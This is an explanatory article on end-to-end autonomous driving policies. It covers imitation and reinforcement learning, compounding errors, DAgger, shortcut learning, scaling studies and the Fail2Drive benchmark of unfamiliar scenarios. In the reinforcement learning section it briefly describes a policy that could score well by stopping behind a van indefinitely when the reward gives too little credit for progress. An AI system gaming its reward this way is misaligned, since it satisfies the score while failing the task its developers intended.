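# Reinforcement learning for end-to-end autonomous driving: failures on undertrained scenarios and learning from experience

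## What is an end-to-end driving policy, and how is it trained?

An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network that takes in data from a car's cameras and other sensors and outputs a planned path, or direct commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and training means changing those weights until the outputs improve. "End-to-end" means that developers train the network as a whole, from sensor input to driving decision, to improve the final plan. Such policies handle ordinary traffic well but do much worse in situations that were rare or missing in their training. Developers hope to narrow that gap with reinforcement learning (roughly, training by trial and error) and by using a fleet's own failures as new training data.

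### Separate modules or one network

The older way to build a self-driving car is to chain together separate modules. Perception finds the vehicles, people and lane markings around the car. Prediction estimates where the vehicles and people will go, planning picks a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. Each module has its own test, so when the car does something odd, engineers have a fair chance of finding the module at fault.

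When a modular car comes up behind a delivery van parked half on the kerb of a two-way street, its perception module reduces the camera images to a list of objects. The list gives the van's width and distance, records that it is stationary, and includes a cyclist in the opposite lane. The prediction module adds that the van will probably stay put and that the cyclist will draw level with it in four seconds. The planner works from this list alone, perhaps with a rule for waiting until the other lane is free. If the van's door were slightly ajar, a careful human would leave more room, but the planner never receives that information unless an engineer decided in advance to include doors in the list.

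In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this an interface problem. Engineers tune perception for detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning, and the planner works from delayed or coarse summaries that omit some of the sensor data. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* that errors also accumulate from one module to the next.

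In the end-to-end car, a single network receives the same camera frames, along with the car's speed and a route instruction such as "straight on". The first layers detect edges and textures. Later layers combine the views from different cameras, and often from the last few moments, into an internal map of the street, which many designs lay out as a view from above. The final layers use this map to compute a path, such as a row of points for the car to reach at half-second intervals, swinging out around the van and back into the lane. A controller converts the points into steering and speed. A fraction of a second later, new frames arrive and the network computes a new path. Nobody wrote a rule about open doors, but if the drivers in the training recordings gave more room to vans with open doors, training can strengthen any internal signals that accompany an open door, because those signals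 help the network get the path right.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, wrote in an October 2025 post that "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs" (quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*). A gradient measures how a small change in each weight would alter the error in the final output. In a modular car, a bad path gives engineers a reason to correct the planner. Training an end-to-end network on the same error also adjusts the layers that process the image.

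Elluswamy also argues that judgements such as whether to steer around a puddle or briefly use an empty oncoming lane are hard to write as code and easier to learn from human drivers. There is a commercial motive too. Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Alex Kendall, chief executive of the London company Wayve, expects to enter new markets quickly because Wayve does not have to map the roads and write code for local quirks first. Kendall and Elluswamy both have such systems to sell. In the same story, Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, agreed that end-to-end models should be faster to develop and deploy, but added, "I wouldn't say that one technology is safer than the other."

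The drawback is that engineers find it harder to see why the car did what it did. Nissan plans to put Wayve's system into a van in Japan, and its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called it the most advanced but "difficult to peer into". Guan and colleagues note that a jointly trained model can be harder to debug than a modular one.

The term "end-to-end" is also broader than it sounds. Many current end-to-end networks still identify lanes, objects and free space before planning a path. Guan and colleagues count these networks as end-to-end because developers train the intermediate steps to improve the final plan. Most research systems now output a path instead of the steering angles that early systems produced, partly because engineers can check a path against obstacles and road edges before the car follows it.

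### Imitation and reinforcement

In machine learning, a policy is anything that picks an action based on the current situation. For a driving policy, the action is the planned path or the control command.

Most driving policies begin with imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce what human drivers, or another expert, did in recorded situations. For example, the training program takes a recording of someone passing a parked van, gives the network the frames from just before the manoeuvre, and compares the network's predicted path with the one the human drove. It adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, then moves on to the next recording. Imitation learning is practical because recordings of human driving are plentiful and no one has to define good driving.

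Each demonstration records only one driver's choice. One driver swings out past the van at once while another waits for the cyclist, and both choices are fine. A network trained to minimise its average distance from the two paths may produce one in between, which leads towards the rear corner of the van. This is one reason many newer policies produce several candidate paths and rank them.

Reinforcement learning trains the policy with a score instead of a recording. The policy usually acts in a simulator, because trial and error around real cyclists would be too dangerous. A rollout is one run through a situation, which here might last from the first sight of the van until the car is back in its lane. The reward is a number that scores each step or outcome, with a large penalty for touching the cyclist, a small one for harsh braking, and some credit for getting down the street. Over many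 rollouts with varying actions, the training program raises the probability of the actions that led to higher reward. The best path doesn't have to appear in any recording. But someone has to choose the reward values, and if progress earns too little credit, a policy can score well by stopping behind the van and staying there.

Imitation usually comes first, followed by reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues describe imitation as a way to give a policy basic competence in normal driving, and reinforcement learning as a way to refine it towards goals that recordings capture poorly, such as safety margins over a longer stretch of road. Developers call this later stage post-training, which means further training of an already trained policy, usually on selected hard cases.

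### Tests, and the situations that cause trouble

The two basic ways to test a policy are open-loop and closed-loop. An open-loop test compares the policy's planned path with a recording of a human drive, and the plan doesn't affect what the policy sees next. If the policy plans to pass 20 centimetres too close to a van, the next frame still shows the view from the human driver's position. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what it sees next, as they would on a road. After the same error, the next frame shows the car 20 centimetres closer to the van, and the policy has to recover or hit it.

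Open-loop tests need little computation and are easy to repeat, but Guan and colleagues stress that they cannot measure recovery from the policy's own mistakes. Closed-loop simulation can, but it requires heavy computation, and the simulator never quite matches a real street. Some benchmarks combine features of both. They use real sensor recordings and score the consequences of the plan, but the other road users move as they did in the recording, whatever the car does. A good score on any of these tests shows only how the policy performed on that test. Test scores, collisions in simulation and events on public roads are three different kinds of evidence.

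Driving is hard to learn and to test because of the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together account for much of the risk. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, gives the example of a vehicle on fire on the road ahead. Even if the lane beside it is free, the right decision is to take another route or turn around. An individual driver may never encounter a burning vehicle, but a fleet that covers millions of miles will, along with mattresses on the road and traffic lights that show red and green together.

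Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it encounters in use. It occurs, for example, when a policy trained only on dry Californian streets is used in a snowy town with unfamiliar road signs. A policy can also cause the shift itself by drifting into a position on the road that does not appear in the recordings of human driving.

An undertrained scenario is a driving situation that was rare or absent in a policy's training data or simulations. Whether a scenario is undertrained therefore depends on the policy. Vans parked half on the kerb are common in London, but they may be undertrained for a policy whose training data came from wide suburban roads. A burning vehicle stops being an undertrained scenario for a policy that has trained on enough simulated ones, even if it remains rare on the road.

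### History

End-to-end driving dates back to 1989, when ALVINN, a small neural network from Carnegie Mellon University, turned images of a road into steering commands. Nvidia revived the idea in 2016 with PilotNet, a network trained on human demonstrations that steered a car on real roads using a front camera. These early systems were single networks that output controls directly, and they struggled with rare situations and unfamiliar places. Their input also did not include the route, which determines the correct steering at a junction. In 2018, conditional imitation learning addressed this by adding a command such as "turn left" to the input. In 2023, UniAD combined detection, tracking, mapping and prediction in one network organised around the final plan, and much recent research follows that pattern.

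### Commercial systems in 2026

Wayve, the plainest case, describes its technology as "based on end-to-end AI". On 3 September 2026, it launched supervised rides in London with Uber (Wayve, 2026). In the funding announcement that Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan carried, Wayve also called end-to-end AI the industry's chosen path. Popa (2026) reported in *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars* that Mercedes-Benz, Wayve's next big customer, will put the system into production cars within two years, as driving assistance rather than as a robotaxi.

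Tesla uses the same word for its design and relies on cameras alone, where Wayve's software can work with a range of sensors.

Huawei's system is harder to classify. According to KrASIA, the earlier ADS 3.0 used an end-to-end model and had too few rare cases in its data. In April 2025 Huawei introduced a two-part design. Global China EV described it as a "World Engine" in the cloud, which generates difficult scenarios, and a "World Action Model" in the vehicle. Huawei keeps that division in its current ADS 5 and does not use the term "end-to-end" in its product description. It classes the system as assisted driving and requires the driver to stay attentive.

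In December 2025, Waymo said its model had advantages over "pure end-to-end or modular approaches". The parts of that model pass learned signals to one another, and training corrections run through all of them, much as in Elluswamy's description of Tesla. But the model also produces explicit representations of objects and road layouts, and a separate onboard layer checks the planned paths. According to Claims Journal, Waymo holds that end-to-end models alone cannot guarantee safety in a large service. Much of Waymo's system would still count as end-to-end under the broad definition in the survey by Guan and colleagues, so the disagreement seems to be about what else a system needs besides the learned model.

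Volkswagen's robotaxis use a system from the supplier Mobileye that runs learned and rule-based components side by side. Christian Senger, who heads the programme, predicted in Autocar's *A ride in UK's first autonomous taxi reveals the future* that "Regulators in Europe will not accept end-to-end AI", though his programme competes with companies developing end-to-end systems.

### What "self-improvement" means here

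A driving policy's weights almost always stay fixed during a trip, although Wayve advertises a "fleet learning loop" and Waymo a "flywheel", phrases that suggest the car improves as it drives. The policy responds to the street in front of it and may keep a short memory of recent frames, but a car that handles a burning van badly on Monday will still be using the same network if it meets another on Tuesday.

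Developers change the driving software in a data centre. In the sequence Xu and colleagues describe, the car records events such as emergency braking or a near miss and uploads them. Developers then train a candidate version, test it on stored cases, and release it to a small part of the fleet or a single region. If safety metrics get worse there, the operator switches back to the previous version. Waymo describes a similar process, in which a new version reaches the road only after the company's safety process has approved it. This cycle of recording failures, turning them into training material, retraining, testing and releasing is the self-improvement loop.

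The word "online" can mislead in the same way. Huawei lists "Online Reinforcement Learning" under its World Engine, which runs in the cloud. "Online" here is a machine-learning term meaning that the policy generates new rollouts during training instead of learning from a fixed set of old ones.

Developers keep training out of the car partly because onboard computing power is limited. Waymo writes that its largest models are too big to run on vehicles, so it trains smaller ones to copy them. Testing is probably the better reason, because a car that updated its own weights would be running a version no one had tested. Over time, cars in the same fleet would also start to drive differently.

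Federated learning comes closest to an exception. Each participant computes weight changes from its own data and sends only those changes to a central server. Xu and colleagues, working from public descriptions, list it among the methods of the Chinese carmaker XPeng. Even then, the server merges the changes and the cars receive the result as an update. So a flaw in the policy is present in every car that runs the same version and stays there until the next release.

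## Why does a policy trained on human driving fail where its data are thin?

A policy trained by imitation drives worst in situations that its recordings barely cover. The lack of examples is only part of the explanation, since a human who has never seen a burning vehicle will usually manage to avoid one. Imitation learning also causes problems of its own, some of which remain no matter how much driving a company records.

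### Training minimises an average

Imitation learning adjusts the policy's weights to reduce the training loss, the mean error over all recorded examples. Each example counts equally, so a situation influences the trained policy in proportion to how often it appears in the recordings.

Suppose that scenes with a police officer waving traffic through a red light make up 0.03% of driving, about the rarity that Waymo's benchmark of unusual situations aims for. A policy decides wrongly in 1% of ordinary moments and in every moment with the officer. Its average error rate is

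0.9997 × 1% + 0.0003 × 100% = 1.0297%.

If the policy handled the officer as well as it handles everything else, its average error rate would be 1%. Failing with the officer every time adds only 0.03 percentage points. Cutting the ordinary error rate from 1% to 0.9% would lower the average by 0.1 points, more than three times as much as learning to obey the officer. When training time is limited, improving ordinary driving therefore lowers the average more.

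The officer also appears rarely during training. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Waymo's traffic-prediction models on batches of 512 examples, adjusting the weights after each batch. At that size, about one random batch in seven would include the officer, usually in just one example.

If a network had unlimited capacity and plenty of examples of the officer, training could reduce both errors. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) explains that engineers can't count on this because the set of possible camera images is enormous, and perhaps no network of a given design can handle all of them. Engineers therefore hope for a network that works well on average over the images it receives.

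*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes most real driving as either a few simple behaviours or a heavy tail of complex reactions to rare events. Even ordinary manoeuvres are unevenly represented. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) used an NVIDIA dataset in which 91.8% of the data was lane keeping, 5.2% turns and 3% lane changes. When they gave their policy three cameras instead of one, its overall score hardly changed, and only a breakdown by manoeuvre showed that turns and lane changes had improved by 4 to 5%. An overall score could hide failures on these less common manoeuvres in the same way.

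The usual loss also doesn't account for the consequences of an error. It measures distance from the recorded path, so a half-metre deviation gets the same penalty whether it takes the car onto empty tarmac or into a cyclist.

### Small errors lead to unfamiliar places

On a street with parked cars on both sides, a policy steers a few centimetres too far to the right. The next frame shows the cars on the right slightly closer than in most of the recordings, where human drivers kept to the middle. The policy is a little less reliable on this view, so it is more likely to make another error, which would take the car to a position the recordings cover even less.

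Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how bad this can get. Divide a stretch of driving into T steps, with one decision at each. Let ε be the probability that the policy decides differently from the expert in situations that the expert's driving produces. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, with 1 the worst. If every error stayed isolated, the expected total cost would be at most Tε. In the worst case, though, a single error takes the policy into situations it hasn't learned to handle, and every later step goes wrong too.

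*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the argument. For the first error to come at step t, the policy must get t − 1 steps right and then one wrong, which has probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. From then on it pays the full cost for the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Adding this up over all possible values of t gives

Σ ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹(T − t + 1) ≤ ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ T²ε.

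Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second and departs from the expert once in a thousand decisions (ε = 0.001). Over ten seconds of driving, T = 100, so Tε is 0.1 and T²ε is 10, a hundred times as much. Over 20 seconds, Tε doubles and T²ε quadruples.

For these numbers, the sum is about 4.9 if an error is equally likely at every step. It can reach the full 10 if the errors bunch at the start. For example, a policy might be perfect except at the first of the 100 decisions, pulling out of a side street, where it errs with probability 0.1. Its average error rate is still 0.001, but if a bad start spoils all 100 steps, the expected number of spoiled steps is 0.1 × 100 = 10.

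Recovery is usually easier than this on real roads, because lanes have some width and human drivers wander within them enough to show a policy how to drift back. Bagnell suggests reading T as the time over which one mistake can keep causing others, rather than the length of the whole trip. That time might be a second or two on a wide, empty road, but between the parked cars it could last until the vehicle hits a wing mirror.

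### Asking the expert about the policy's own mistakes

The trouble with T²ε comes from measuring ε in the wrong place. The expert's situations tell engineers little about how the policy will do in its own. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, that collects training data where the policy actually goes:

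1. Train a policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the policy drive. For each situation it reaches, the expert supplies the action they would have taken. The program stores this answer without carrying it out, so the policy continues along its own, possibly bad, path.
3. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
4. Repeat, and at the end keep the policy that does best in validation.

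The proof of the better bound starts with the expert's drive and replaces the expert with the policy one step at a time. First the policy takes one step and the expert finishes the drive, then the policy takes two steps and the expert finishes, and so on until the policy drives all T steps. Each extra step raises the cost only if the policy picks a different action from the expert. The probability of such a disagreement is ε, now measured in the situations the policy itself reaches. Ross and colleagues write u for the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The policy's total cost is therefore at most uTε higher than the expert's.

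With u = 1, the example above gives 0.1. If a wrong action adds the equivalent of five bad steps before the expert straightens the car, it gives 0.5. But if one error can ruin the rest of the drive even with the expert at the wheel, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without some further assumption, no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert during training. DAgger therefore helps with mistakes that a good driver could still correct.

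The ε in DAgger's bound may also be larger than the original ε, because the policy must also learn what the expert would do in awkward positions, not just easy ones. According to Bagnell, either the learning problem becomes too hard or one of the policies along the way achieves roughly Tε. The guarantee needs more rounds of training as T grows, and the formal proof covers simpler learning methods than today's deep networks. Bagnell reports that DAgger works remarkably well even where the proof does not apply.

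Ross and colleagues compared ordinary imitation with DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so bad steering sends the kart over the edge. With ordinary imitation, more laps driven by a human brought no improvement, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed no recoveries. Bagnell reports that the kart still fell three to four times per lap. DAgger added data from the policy's own mistakes, using one lap per round, or about 1,000 examples, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off. The test used a small linear controller on a single track at a fixed speed, which is much simpler than city driving, but it isolates the benefit of training on the policy's own mistakes.

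DAgger requires an expert who stays available throughout training and judges situations they would never have got into. On the street with the parked cars, someone would have to let a half-trained policy drift towards the mirrors while a human turned a steering wheel that had no effect. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) point out that it may not be possible to put a human driver in such danger. A simulator removes the danger, and a program can sometimes replace the human. In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., Ross and colleagues' expert was a planning program that could look up the game's internal state and calculate exactly what each action would lead to. No such program exists for a real street, and most imitation learning still relies on fixed recordings.

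### Cues that go with an action without causing it

A policy trained on human driving can rely on something that accompanies the driver's action but does not cause it, which De Haan and colleagues call causal confusion. In their example, a camera films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly. When the policy drives, the light stays off until the policy itself brakes, so a policy that brakes only when the light is on won't stop for a pedestrian. A policy trained on the same images with the dashboard covered has less information but drives better, because it can only use the road scene.

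Engineers can hide the dashboard from a policy, but it is harder to hide the car's own motion, which reveals much the same information. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light. Suppose it waits for 30 seconds and then drives for 10, with ten decisions a second. A policy that repeats the previous action gets 399 of the 400 decisions right, an accuracy of 99.75%. Its only mistake is failing to set off when the light turns green. On the road, its previous action would always be "brake", so it would never set off.

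Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem. They argue that it arises when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can infer the previous action from its inputs. Two successive camera frames are often enough. They tested this on six simulated robots and found that the imitators' actions were more predictable from their own past actions than the expert's were. The more an imitator repeated itself, the worse it tended to perform, and some imitators of a running robot never started moving.

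In simulated driving also, a policy that predicted recordings better drove worse. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results by Wang and colleagues, who trained two policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, one with access to the car's past positions and one without. The policy with the history predicted held-out recordings better, scoring 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). But when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other policy did and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The collision counts varied a lot, so the exact ratio deserves little weight.

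This failure has several names. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* calls it the inertia problem because policies learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) groups "inertia", "copycat" and "causal confusion" together. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some researchers reject the causal explanation and blame distribution shift driven by feedback from the policy's own actions, but concludes that under either name the problem remains "a standing hazard of imitation learning". More recordings don't obviously help, since a thousand more red lights leave the ratio at 399 to 1.

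Current driving policies are still prone to learning shortcuts. The research group KE:SAI released a camera-only policy in November 2026 and explained its training in *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026). Most driving is uneventful, so a car's current speed usually predicts its future speed well. A policy that relies on this keeps going and brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. KE:SAI found a second shortcut, in which a policy may steer towards the target points that mark its intended route even when one of them is off the road.

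Its remedy is to withhold both cues at first. The network learns to interpret camera images before it gets the car's speed, and it learns to drive before it gets any target points. Even in the last stage, 75% of the training examples have no target points. This order worked better than giving the planner target points from the start with the same amount of computation. Wen and colleagues had earlier used a second network to remove information about the previous action that doesn't help predict the next one. De Haan and colleagues trained policies for many possible sets of causes, then picked the right set by asking an expert or by letting the policies act and comparing their rewards.

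Open-loop tests can miss the problem completely because the frames come from the human's recorded drive. *Driving on Memory* (2026) describes a simple planner with no camera input that scored competitively on nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, using little more than the car's own motion and a navigation command. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) concludes that low error on such a test is weak evidence that a planner reasons over the scene.

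A policy may detect a hazard and still fail to act on it. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites work in which planners barely changed their paths when researchers badly corrupted the images, but reacted strongly to a change in the reported speed. The paper notes that this could mean either that the network has no internal signal for the hazard or that it has one that never influences the path. Training on more pictures of hazards might fix the first problem but do little for the second.

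### Good drivers leave few mistakes to learn from

The better the recorded drivers are, the fewer examples a policy sees of recovering from a mistake. If the right front wheel drops off the tarmac onto gravel at 100 km/h, a driver who steers back sharply may shoot across into oncoming traffic, so it is safer to ease off the accelerator and steer back gently. A policy can learn this from recordings only if some of the drivers let a wheel drop off, and companies try to record drivers who don't. Baniodeh and colleagues, for example, used only demonstrations by Waymo's safety drivers to keep quality high, which is sensible for most purposes.

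In the Super Mario Bros. test, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the recordings never showed Mario standing right up against one. A policy trained only on these recordings sometimes jumped too late and got stuck against the obstacle. More demonstrations from the expert didn't help. The DAgger policies eventually learned to get free, because they got stuck often enough during training for the expert to show them how.

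*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi's autonomous driving team, says that driving logs contain few dangerous deviations and recoveries, and none of the situations that the learned policy will create through its own driving.

The recordings also contain little information about where danger begins. If one driver passes a cyclist with 1.5 metres to spare and another with 40 centimetres, both recordings end without a collision. The imitation loss does not mark the second pass as a near miss, so it rewards the policy equally for copying either.

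Adding recordings of crashes would not solve this on its own. Imitation learning copies the recorded action, so a crash is useful only if someone labels what the driver should have done or the training method can use bad outcomes to teach the policy what to avoid. A shortage of crashes also affects world models, the learned simulators that some developers use to train driving policies, when those models are trained on the same recordings.

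For simple errors, engineers can create the missing examples. According to Bagnell, Dean Pomerleau, who built ALVINN, was already using synthetic data and emphasising hard examples. Naumann and colleagues suggest generating paths that lead a drifting car back to the centre of its lane. The shape of the road determines the correct path in that case, but when a cyclist falls in front of the car, a person or an algorithm must first work out a good response.

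### What more data buys

The obvious remedy is to record more driving. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that models trained on millions of hours of fleet data respond appropriately to construction zones, emergency vehicles and odd pedestrian behaviour that nobody programmed them to handle. This ability is evidence for scale, but a safety case would also have to establish how often the models get it wrong.

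In the largest of the scaling studies here, Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo trained 84 models of different sizes on about 447,000 hours of driving. Prediction error fell roughly as a power law in computation, so each tenfold increase in computation cut the error by about the same proportion. To make the best use of extra computation, model size should grow about 1.5 times as fast as the dataset. By their fitted exponents, the best model for ten times the computation is about 4.3 times as large and trained on 2.8 times as many examples.

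Baniodeh and colleagues then tested the models in 30-second closed-loop simulations of scenes chosen for interest and variety. A run counted as a failure if the policy caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Failures also fell as computation grew, which is the best evidence here that scale improves driving as well as prediction. Earlier studies often found that open-loop scores predicted closed-loop driving poorly, but those studies compared models of different designs, whereas this one varied the scale of a single design.

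Two features of the study limit what we can conclude from it about end-to-end driving. Its models took as input a tidy description of nearby objects, road lines and traffic lights, not camera images. The power law also fitted the results better with an added constant, which represents error that more computation would not remove. The researchers don't know whether the constant reflects real unpredictability in traffic or the limits of their dataset and inputs. They also caution that they tested too narrow a range of computation to establish a power law for driving performance.

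NVIDIA's study did use camera images. Naumann and colleagues trained a small end-to-end policy on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving and measured how far its predicted position three seconds ahead was from the human's. Going from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the average error from 93.6 to 91.2 centimetres. In other words, another 4,096 hours of driving bought 2.4 centimetres. From the fitted curve, they estimated how much more data further gains would take:

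| Further reduction in average error | Additional hours of driving |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 |
| 3% | about 29,000 |
| 5% | about 273,000 |

These figures may be too optimistic. An earlier fit to the smaller datasets had predicted that the policy would reach its final score with about 4,800 hours of data, but it took 8,192. The curve also levels off and implies that even unlimited data would reduce the error by less than 7% beyond that score.

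However, part of that ceiling was due to the network. When Naumann and colleagues replaced the image-processing part with one about twice as large, the policy matched the old score with roughly 3,000 hours of data, 63% less than before. A developer who sees diminishing returns may therefore need to try a bigger model before concluding that more data won't help.

In closed-loop tests, Naumann and colleagues measured how far the policy drove in a simulator before leaving the road. The distance increased with training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at around one kilometre, while the open-loop scores kept improving. Larger planning networks didn't help, and neither did making the training images look more like the simulator's. The researchers attributed the plateau partly to the policy reaching situations it had not trained on, as in the compounding argument. They tested only two motorway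 scenarios with little traffic, so the result is weak evidence about driving in general. But *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), which used a different dataset, ONE-Drive, also found a power law in open-loop tests and none in closed-loop tests.

The Waymo result shows that closed-loop driving can improve with scale, at least when a model doesn't have to interpret images. The two camera-based studies give little reason to expect the same improvement from more hours of recordings alone. Neither finding shows what happens in rare situations, because an overall failure count also averages over common and rare ones. Even in turns, which are common, the NVIDIA study's position error was still about twice that in lane keeping after 8,192 hours of recordings.

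Random recording is a slow way to gather examples of the police officer at the red light. At 0.03% of driving, such scenes take up about two and a half of 8,192 hours. The 273,000 hours needed for a 5% better average would add about 82 more. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that in the ONE-Drive study, adding rare scenarios helped more than adding randomly sampled ones. But developers can only add rare scenarios they have thought of or their cars have already encountered.

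## How much worse do policies drive in situations they were not trained on?

In a simulator test from April 2026, seven learned driving models finished 63% of familiar routes without an infraction, but 48% of routes that differed only in one unfamiliar feature. The size of the drop depended heavily on what had changed. The best models still braked well for most unfamiliar things in front of them, but none of them stopped for a wall across the road.

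Ordinary benchmarks cannot measure how much worse policies drive in situations they were not trained on. Most closed-loop research uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and tests policies on the same types of scenario they trained on. A policy can then score well by memorising how CARLA lays out a roadworks site.

### One change at a time

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) contains 100 pairs of CARLA routes that average 219 metres. The two routes in a pair share their location, traffic and destination. One uses standard CARLA content, and the other introduces a change from one of 17 new kinds of scenario. For instance, a zebra crosses the road instead of a pedestrian. The rules forbid developers from training on the new scenarios but let them start from large models trained on other data.

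The success rate (SR) is the share of routes that a model finishes without any infraction. The driving score (DS) gives partial credit, multiplying the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. Gerstenecker and colleagues also combine the two in a harmonic mean, 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR).

| Model | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes | Relative fall |
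|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Average | 63.0% | 48.0% | 22.8% |

The average fall of 22.8% is relative to each model's result on familiar routes. *BLUE* (2026) gives the formula that the benchmark applies to each model: 100 × (changed − familiar) / familiar. The average fall is 15 percentage points, with the share of failed routes rising from 37% to 52%. For PlanT 2.0, the best model on familiar routes, that share nearly tripled, from 15% to 42%.

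Nearly all the changed routes are solvable with perfect information. A rule-based program with full access to the simulator's data succeeded on 97.0% of the familiar routes and 95.3% of the changed ones. Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios, so its result isn't evidence that hand-written rules work better in unfamiliar situations.

### Where the models failed

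The researchers looked more closely at HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0, the four models with a combined score above 70 on familiar routes.

| What changed | Example | Average fall in combined score | Average score on changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour needed | Waiting at a fully blocked road | 53.6% | 39 |
| An obstacle to steer around | A parked car at an odd angle | 33.6% | 41 |
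| A reason to brake | An animal crossing | 7.2% | 76 |
| Something irrelevant | Roadworks in the opposite lane | 4.4% | 86 |

The fully blocked road has trucks, vans or hay bales across it, and the car has to wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes them. TransFuser++ lost the least here, 26.7%. It is the only one of the seven with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, but it still did not stop reliably. In one run it detected a vehicle in its way but planned to continue at full speed.

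The wall is a harsher version of the same problem. Four of the five walls carry a full-size photograph of a road. All four models' scores fell from about 100 to zero. SimLingo bent its planned path to follow the road in the photograph and correctly identified a vehicle there. The photograph can't fully explain the failures, because the fifth wall is plain brick and a score of zero means that no model passed that case either. Lidar did not help TransFuser++, although a laser scanner measures the same flat surface whatever image is on it.

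In another scenario, a small group of pedestrians walks along the car's lane, sometimes pausing. The car should follow at a distance or overtake safely. SimLingo's score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, with a collision in 87% of cases. SimLingo also generates descriptions of its driving, and these often mentioned following a car or cyclist that did not exist. It slowed down, as it would behind a slow vehicle, but then got too close to the pedestrians.

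At roadworks, some models relied on particular objects to decide how to drive. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the main warning sign from a construction site, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33.2 to zero, while SimLingo lost only about a quarter of its score. PlanT 2.0 depended on the cones instead. Its score fell from 100 to zero when they were removed, even though the large sign was still standing in the road. They conclude that the models have learned associations such as "construction sign, so change lanes" rather than how to work out where there is free space to drive. This is another case of relying on cues that merely accompany the right action.

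Tests with custom obstacles support this reading. The researchers built the obstacles from objects that CARLA does not normally place in the road. Three of the four models scored below 12 and TransFuser++ scored 22.8, even where the obstacle was large and clearly visible in both camera and lidar data. Many of the objects came from the same source as CARLA's own, so an unfamiliar graphics style probably did not cause the low scores.

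Braking transferred much better. Policies often braked for deer and zebras as they would for pedestrians, apparently because of the animals' upright shape and visible legs, but frequently failed to brake for pigs and crocodiles. Policies also relied on a subtler shortcut at junctions, where only emergency vehicles take the right of way in standard CARLA scenarios. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had noticeably more collisions when an ordinary car took it instead.

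### Knowing where everything is

PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects from the simulator instead of using cameras, so poor images and missed detections cannot explain its errors. Its combined score fell by 25.0% on the changed routes, the most of any model, which put it below TransFuser++. On the fully blocked road its score fell by 69.5%, more than that of any model that had to detect the obstacle itself. It also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that wasn't in its way, because the mailbox stood roughly where CARLA puts cones at a construction site.

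Perception alone therefore doesn't explain the failures. Other models, such as HiP-AD and TransFuser++, did have perception problems and often placed a badly parked car in CARLA's usual parking position, whatever its real angle. But perfect perception would not correct a planner's wrong idea of when to change lanes. PlanT 2.0, however, works from a simplified list of objects, which may omit details that would help it handle an unfamiliar shape.

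### What the pairs isolate

Location and traffic stay the same within each pair, so any difference must come from the added feature or from chance. This is an advantage over comparing an easy set of roads with a hard one. The researchers ran each model with three random seeds to reduce the effect of chance.

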